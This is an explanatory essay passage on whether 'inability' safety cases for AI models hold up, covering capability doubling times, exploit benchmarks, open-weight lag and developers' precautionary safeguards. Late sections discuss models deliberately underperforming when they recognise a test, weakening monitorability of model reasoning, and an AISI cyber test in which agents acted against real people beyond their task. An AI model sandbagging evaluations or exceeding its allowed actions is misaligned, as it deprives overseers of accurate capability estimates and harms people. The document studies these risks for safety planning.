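The difficulty of multiplying a time horizon by a given factor also depends on where the horizon starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models are well past that flat stretch, but tasks in other fields could have flat stretches too, and a margin that spanned one would disappear much sooner than the formula predicts.

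The doubling time depends on what testers count. In SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop, models try to steal simulated funds from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues report that the total stolen doubled every 1.1 months for Anthropic's older models and has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At that rate, a fourfold margin lasts six weeks. However, the updated test has only 12 contracts, so one valuable contract can change the total a lot. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12. That leaves little room for higher scores, so the trend on this test will probably flatten even if models keep getting better.

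The rate of progress isn't constant. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, and thinks AI probably drove much of that speed-up, though it found no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). A developer who relied on the slower trend would have expected a margin to last almost twice as long as it did.

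Epoch AI also found an acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real research work. At 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, margins for messy work may last much longer than the formula suggests. This gives less reassurance about exploits, because an attacker can check them by running them.

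Laboratory biology has hardly any trend data to put into the formula. The Active Site trial measured novices' success with one generation of models, and estimating a doubling time requires at least two comparable measurements.

### Thirty-two days

On March 6, 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues described a wide gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues reported 32 days later, on April 7, that Mythos Preview had largely closed the gap on the Firefox test.

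On METR's trend, ability should grow by about 22% in 32 days, but the success rate on that test rose roughly ninetyfold, from 0.8% to 72%. Success rates on tasks with many steps can exaggerate progress. But the improvement would still be very large if an exploit took ten independent steps, since the reliability of each step would have to rise from 62% to 97%.

The two publications are 32 days apart, but the gap may have closed sooner. The April report describes about a month of testing, so Mythos Preview probably existed when the March statement appeared, or very soon afterwards. Readers who were reassured by the statement may have been relying on a gap that the company's newest model had already closed.

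Opus 4.6 hadn't changed, and its exploit score in April was still close to zero. A safety case limited to that model could have held. The broader claim that defenders had an advantage failed because it depended on every model attackers might get.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer therefore can't expect a gap to last just because nobody is trying to close it. The gap did not close for every target, though. Mythos Preview also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

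### When the ability becomes free to download

Defenders' time to prepare also depends on how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the weights once they are published.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because there are fewer of these simulations. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and reports that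 the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

Open-weight models can also be cheap. AISI estimates that a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. This estimate differs from AISI's partly because Epoch AI used its own index and tested a later model, so comparing them doesn't show that the lag has grown. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to twelve months.

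Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. By October 29, Epoch AI had used the model to create working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The victim would only have to click once. Less than eight months earlier, Anthropic had described exploitation as the hard part, though starting from a published fix made the task easier.

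### What developers did when inability became doubtful

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, including filters to block help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model weights. Anthropic added them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, though it had not established that it had. In July, OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent, as described earlier. In August, Google DeepMind also applied precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

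These companies stopped arguing that their models lacked the ability before anyone had shown that the models had it. The Active Site trial, which ran that summer with models from all three, was too imprecise to show whether the safeguards had been necessary.

Cheng and colleagues say Mythos Preview's demonstrated skill at developing exploits was a main reason for limiting its release to selected partners through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing critical software. The aim was to let these partners start repairing important systems before similar models became widely available. Anthropic also began blocking suspicious cyber requests more aggressively, with a verification program so that defenders could keep working.

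After such decisions, a developer can still make an inability argument about a harm that is more difficult to cause. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic has moved its argument from known weapons to novel ones, for which its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold. Changing a threshold can be reasonable when knowledge of the risk improves, but a reviewer should check whether the developer would have made the same change if the model had scored lower.

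### When a model fails on purpose

All of these estimates assume that the model tried. A model that recognizes a test and deliberately does worse is harder to catch than one that refuses. It could answer a harmless-looking quiz well and then fail the dangerous task on purpose, producing the gap that a developer hopes to rely on.

Testers can look for signs of this in the text a model writes while reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

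Readouts of a model's internal activity are another source of evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's use of them in Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. The audit looked at conduct, where the usual worry is that a model behaves better under test, whereas the worry for an inability argument is that the model performs worse.

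Suppose a model deliberately failed 43% of its attempts at a dangerous task and tried its best in the rest. A tester would measure a true success rate of 10% as 5.7%, but would still almost certainly see at least one success in 100 attempts. Occasional awareness of being tested therefore makes a margin look wider than it is but doesn't hide the ability. A model that recognizes nearly every dangerous test is a more serious problem, because it could score zero by failing deliberately, however capable it was.

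More attempts wouldn't help with such a model. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations might, since it restored hidden performance in earlier experiments, but researchers had trained those models to underperform. In its risk report, Anthropic says its assessment of misaligned behavior is limited because awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes and abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

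### What the extra time is worth

Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because they consider it "the simplest and best understood argument" for why a system won't do something. A developer who can show inability doesn't have to show that filters will stop a determined attacker, or that the model will always behave well. Honest users also avoid the false alarms and approval procedures that come with safeguards.

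A temporary gap can also help defenders. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time to prepare for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if companies release models carelessly, but they expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, but they are now a standard part of securing open-source software.

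Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more pessimistic about how much time restriction can gain. This view was too pessimistic in June 2026, when the leading open model was about level with Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview. But the argument gets stronger as open models improve, and restricting one company's model doesn't slow them down.

Extra time also helps only if defenders use it. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, Mozilla had already found the flaws and written fixes, but users were still exposed because they hadn't received them. A gap better justifies delaying a wide release for a few months while defenders work than publishing weights, which nobody can withdraw.

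### Conditions for relying on a gap

A developer who relies on a gap should test execution directly, with strong elicitation, and should not infer inability from the difference between two scores. These tests can be dangerous. In a cyber test that AISI reported in August 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI had given them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These controls are sensible, but an agent with less access may do worse than an attacker's agent would, so testers should allow for this when they calculate the margin.

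The safety case should state the margin after such deductions. If the measured margin is fourfold but a better setup could plausibly double the model's ability, the usable margin is twofold. At METR's rate, that margin lasts 3.6 months.

Barrett and colleagues propose that a safety case should state how long it is valid. This gives the case an expiry date, which the developer should count from the day of the tests. If the developer releases the model two months later, only 1.6 months remain. An expiry date is of little use for published weights, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that such releases may need more foresight and more future-proof risk models. In practice, the developer would have to show that the model would remain unable to execute the task with any fine-tuning, scaffold or tool the developer can reasonably foresee.

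Some events should trigger a retest before the expiry date, such as the release of a tool that supplies the missing step, a sudden rise in partial scores, or a discovery that the original test measured the wrong thing, as happened with the DNA task. The developer could list these triggers in the revision procedure that Goemans and colleagues ask for.

Regular testing also needs a trigger well below the danger threshold. If ability doubles every *T* months, and a developer tests every *R* months and needs *S* months to put safeguards in place, ability can grow by a factor of 2^((*R*+*S*)/*T*) before the safeguards are ready. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, tests every three months and two months to put safeguards in place, that factor is 2.6, so the work should start once a model comes within a factor of 2.6 of the threshold.

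A jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could skip past any such trigger, so the developer also needs safeguards that would work even if the gap had already closed, such as restricted access, filters and monitoring. Some must be in place before release, because risks now emerge during development, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) points out. Monitoring alone is a poor substitute for a model's inability to execute harmful tasks while the properties that support monitoring are weakening. Restricted access doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's reasoning, but it protects the public only as long as nobody steals the weights and no comparable model is free to download.
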